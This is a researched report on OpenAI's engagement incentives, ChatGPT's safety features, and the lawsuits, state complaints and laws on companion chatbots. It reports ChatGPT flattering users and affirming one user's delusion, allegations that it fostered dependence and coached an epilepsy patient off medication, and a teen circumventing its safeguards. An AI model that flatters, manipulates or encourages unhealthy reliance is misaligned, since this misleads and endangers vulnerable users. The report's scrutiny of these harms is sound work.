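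In May 2026 OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, short notes that let ChatGPT take account of warning signs from earlier conversations. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that its default model did 39% better with the summaries in tests about suicide and self-harm spanning several conversations. It doesn't give the starting rate, so we can't tell how many unsafe replies remained. A 39% improvement could mean a rise from 40% safe replies to 56%, or from 70% to 97%.

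OpenAI tested whether this safeguard made ordinary chats worse. Users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This suggests the safeguard reduces use little, if at all, though preferences between replies don't measure whether users come back.

### Which safeguards cost OpenAI use?

OpenAI hasn't published the effect of any safeguard on visits or minutes, so the last column below is a judgment based on how each one works.

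| Safeguard | Can the user avoid it? | Likely effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminders | Yes, with one click | Slightly shorter sessions, but no fewer visits |
| Trusted Contact | Yes, by not setting it up | Almost none |
| Safety summaries | No | Almost none |
| Routing | No | Fewer visits from some people attached to one model |
| Training against emotional reliance | Partly, by choosing a warmer personality | Fewer visits from some attached users |
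| Quiet Hours for teenagers | Yes, unless a parent sets them | Less use in linked families |
| A less flattering default model | Partly, by choosing a warmer personality | Possibly fewer visits from many users |

OpenAI would lose very little by protecting its most attached users. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened attachment. At July's volume of 18 billion messages a week, that is 5.4 million messages a week. Even if all 1.2 million people in the attached group had used ChatGPT every day and then quit, OpenAI would have lost about 0.3% of its daily users, assuming that half of its weekly users open ChatGPT on a given day. In October, it set a goal of increasing daily users by 5%. Many of the conversations that show attachment also carry no ads.

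Of OpenAI's safeguards, making ChatGPT less validating for everyone limits engagement the most. When users found GPT-5 cold, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for subscribers. Two months later, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange".

OpenAI loosened its approach that autumn. In mid-October Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could be more like a friend again. In November OpenAI released the more conversational GPT-5.1 Instant, even though it scored slightly worse for emotional reliance.

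OpenAI kept the reminders, the crisis measures and its test for emotional reliance. It relaxed ChatGPT's tone, which affects the most people and probably does the most to bring them back. This could be reasonable if better training protects vulnerable people while everyone else gets the warmth they want. But the people most likely to choose a friendly personality may include those most likely to become dependent on it. OpenAI could check this by running the test separately for each personality and comparing how many users of each show signs of attachment after several months.

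## What have courts and regulators asked about engagement?

No court has ruled on whether OpenAI designed ChatGPT to hold people's attention. Bereaved families and nine states accuse it of doing so, and a coalition of state attorneys general has demanded its records on engagement and retention. New laws on companion chatbots require crisis procedures and periodic reminders but don't restrict what companies optimize for.

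### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He later confided in it about his anxiety and then about suicide, and he died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August, accusing the company of putting engagement ahead of safety in its design choices, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported.

In the *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, Adam's parents allege that OpenAI built GPT-4o to create psychological dependence, using memory that stored intimate details, human-like expressions of empathy, flattery, and persistent efforts to continue the conversation. They say OpenAI wanted this dependence because it would help the company dominate the market and raise its valuation. Their theory doesn't require longer conversations to earn OpenAI extra fees, and Adam's didn't, because he had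 a Plus subscription.

The parents also point to two changes in OpenAI's rules for its models. They say ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI told its models to give people "a space" to feel heard and not to change the subject or leave the conversation. In February 2025, it took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and asked for extra care instead. The parents allege that Adam's use then grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

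That timing fits their theory but doesn't prove it, because Adam's worsening distress could also explain the increase. OpenAI may also have had a clinical reason for the new rules, since a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person feeling rejected. Internal records of why OpenAI changed the rules would help settle this. The parents make their claims about OpenAI's conduct "upon information and belief", which is legal language for believing something without knowing it firsthand.

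In November 2025, OpenAI told the court that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, 2025). The company said ChatGPT had repeatedly encouraged him to seek help and that he had circumvented its safeguards (Shafaq News, *Chatbot suicide suit*, 2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, accused OpenAI of shifting blame. This dispute concerns the cause of Adam's death rather than how OpenAI uses engagement metrics.

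The Raines could win without proving anything about those metrics. Under strict product liability, a jury decides whether a design was unsafe, regardless of the company's motive. Motive would matter more if the family sought punitive damages, which in California require malice, oppression or fraud.

### Where the private cases stand

In February 2026, the San Francisco court put twelve cases, including the Raines', before one judge. Of the eight cases in the original request, five concerned deaths and two involved minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Grouping the cases avoids duplicated work but doesn't decide who is right.

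More families have sued since. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four cases on 14 October 2026 and expect them to join the earlier group of cases (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. His family alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to maximize engagement (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on 1 December that it was still an open question whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

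In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss a separate suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself. OpenAI had objected that the mother's estate was already suing in state court. The judge found the two cases different enough for both to proceed, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths.

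Several legal disputes could end these cases before a jury hears about ChatGPT's design. Product liability law covers products, but OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what others post, or argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's replies as speech.

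The closest precedent is a suit against the companion-chatbot company Character Technologies, but it offers limited guidance. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, and sources disagree about whether the court treated the chatbot as a product. National Law Review says it did, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defense's point of view, says the question remained open.

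People who use ChatGPT more than they want to will probably struggle to sue. Mondaq reports that in December 2025 a federal court dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because New York law requires a physical injury. Private lawsuits therefore tend to involve deaths and psychosis, which makes them a poor way to find out whether OpenAI encourages slightly too much use among hundreds of millions of people.

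### What the states allege

States can sue over commercial practices without waiting for an injured user to sue. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, and its Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) connects engagement to revenue more directly than the Raines do. It alleges that ChatGPT prolongs conversations to collect training data and to move people to more expensive subscriptions. It also says that ChatGPT's memory, which was on by default, drew users "further and further into engagement".

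Florida's main example is Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT convinced over several weeks that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. ChatGPT told him he would need a paid plan to develop it, and he upgraded immediately. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later examined the logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

Brooks's case shows that a delusional conversation can lead to a subscription, but not that OpenAI intended it to. His conversations took place before September 2025, when OpenAI told its models not to pursue revenue. Florida cites a magazine article for his upgrade, not new evidence from inside the company. Florida also calls sycophancy a "feature" designed to manipulate users, whereas OpenAI describes it as an unintended result of training.

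Florida lists features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use" among OpenAI's unfair practices. Under Florida law, a practice can be unfair without any false statement if it offends public policy and is unethical or substantially injures consumers. So Florida could challenge ChatGPT's design even if OpenAI had never made a promise about time spent using it.

Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). It also wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and to limit the company's collection of children's data. None of the orders listed in EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* would specifically require OpenAI to reveal or change what it optimizes for. In September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, and Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney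 General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* lists the case as undecided.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states also cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and dependency. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they don't amount to eight independent investigations.

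### Who can obtain OpenAI's metrics?

Employees who spoke to reporters provided the best-known internal evidence about engagement, including the "Code Orange" memo and the return-rate results for HH. Other documents have come out in court. In Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, Brockman had to read from his diary, where he had written in 2017 that "making the money for us sounds great and all". The entry shows an early interest in profit, but he wrote it five years before ChatGPT existed.

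A subpoena could produce much more relevant records. New York's attorney general served it on OpenAI on 12 June 2026 on behalf of a coalition of 42 attorneys general, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*. It demands documents about advertising, engagement and retention, and sycophancy. PBS News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would respond "constructively".

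Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former federal technology officials, suggests that investigators ask who approved the flattering April 2025 update, what thresholds it had to meet, and which internal reports had warned of sycophancy. With those answers and the A/B test results for each candidate version, investigators could see whether staff had sacrificed users' interests to raise the rate at which they returned. The public might still not see the answers, because states usually keep such material confidential unless they use it in a lawsuit or describe it in a settlement.

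Private plaintiffs can demand similar documents through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. They too may have to keep the documents confidential until a judge unseals them or the plaintiffs present them at trial.

On 11 September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how their companion-style chatbots affect children and teenagers. It asked how the companies "monetize user engagement", test for harm before and after release, and use what people tell the chatbots.

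The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Companies must answer, but the FTC generally can't publish their trade secrets, so a report on chatbots might describe the industry's practices without revealing OpenAI's own metrics. The FTC had released no findings by the end of 2025. Its earlier 6(b) study of social media and video services took almost four years, from orders in December 2020 to a report in September 2024.

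### Laws on companion chatbots

California and New York have passed laws that regulate how companion chatbots behave. The table describes them as their legislatures first enacted them.

| | California (SB 243) | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Chatbots covered | Human-like ones capable of meeting a user's social needs | Those designed to simulate a continuing human-like relationship |
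| Reminder at least every three hours | For known minors: take a break, and this is an AI | For all users: this is not a human |
| Procedure for suicidal users | Required | Required |
| Limit on optimizing for engagement | None | None |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits by people the violation injured | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |

California's definition probably covers ChatGPT because it depends on what a chatbot can do, and the exception for productivity tools applies only to those with no other use. OpenAI has a better argument for being excluded in New York, which exempts systems that companies design and market primarily for efficiency, research or technical help. New York's definition also covers only chatbots that remember past conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and discuss personal matters.

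Neither reminder would affect much ChatGPT use. Ben, the adult who chats for three hours every Sunday, would get no break reminder in California. In New York, he might see one notice that ChatGPT isn't human.

An earlier draft of SB 243 would have barred companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, the technique that makes slot machines hard to leave. Legislators removed that rule before passing the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed a separate bill, AB 1064, that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably put engagement ahead of required safeguards. He said the bill could lead to a total ban on minors' use of such products.

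From July 2027, California will require companies to report annually on their crisis procedures and the number of times their chatbots referred someone to a crisis service. Companies won't have to report how long people use the chatbots, how often they return or the results of A/B tests.

### Advertising and Europe

Senator Edward Markey wrote to OpenAI and other chatbot companies in January 2026, after OpenAI announced its advertising test. He asked about their plans for ads and warned that companies could exploit people's emotional bonds with chatbots. Companies may answer a senator's letter to avoid embarrassment, but Congress can compel them to answer only through a committee with subpoena power. The states' subpoena is therefore a stronger tool for finding out whether ad revenue affects OpenAI's choice of models.

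Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that materially distorts people's behavior through deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban wouldn't apply to a chatbot just because its users return more often.

More information could come from the EU's Digital Services Act, which imposes extra duties on search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million such users for ChatGPT's search function in 2025, and late that year the European Commission was considering whether to apply those duties to ChatGPT. If the duties applied, OpenAI would have to assess risks to users' mental wellbeing, pay for independent audits, and give regulators data on request.

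### Could a broken promise count as deception?

OpenAI's statement that it does "not optimize for time spent" has legal force even though OpenAI made it voluntarily. Under the FTC's policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove the company meant to deceive. The outcome of a case would depend on what OpenAI's records showed.

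| Practice | Would the statement be deceptive? |
|---|---|
| Staff chose model versions because they increased minutes per user | Probably, because this contradicts the statement |
| Staff chose versions by return rate, and minutes also rose | Harder to prove, because OpenAI had disclosed that it tracks return visits |
| OpenAI withdrew the statement and then began to optimize for minutes | Probably not, though the new practice might be unfair |

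OpenAI hasn't defined "optimize", which gives it some room to defend itself but doesn't fully protect it. Regulators judge the overall impression a statement gives, and a reasonable user might take OpenAI's statement to mean that it doesn't try to make ChatGPT hard to stop using. If staff knew that a version kept people in conversations they didn't want, and released it because users came back more often, regulators could argue that the statement was misleading even if nobody had a target for time spent.

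They would also have to show that the statement mattered to consumers. OpenAI made it while announcing ads, apparently to reassure people that ChatGPT wouldn't become like social media, which suggests OpenAI expected it to matter.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It can obtain an order against the practice and seek penalties if the company violates that order. State laws such as Florida's allow penalties sooner. Private plaintiffs who sue under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property, which free users would find hard to show.

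Plaintiffs can also use OpenAI's published rules without claiming deception. In an October 2026 suit, the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT coached her off her medication before she died. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they note that the Model Spec makes copyright a firm limit but gives its guidance on medical advice less authority. They argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a stricter safeguard. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model she used. A plaintiff suing over emotional reliance could argue the opposite, that OpenAI gave its rule against encouraging isolation the highest authority and must explain why ChatGPT broke it.
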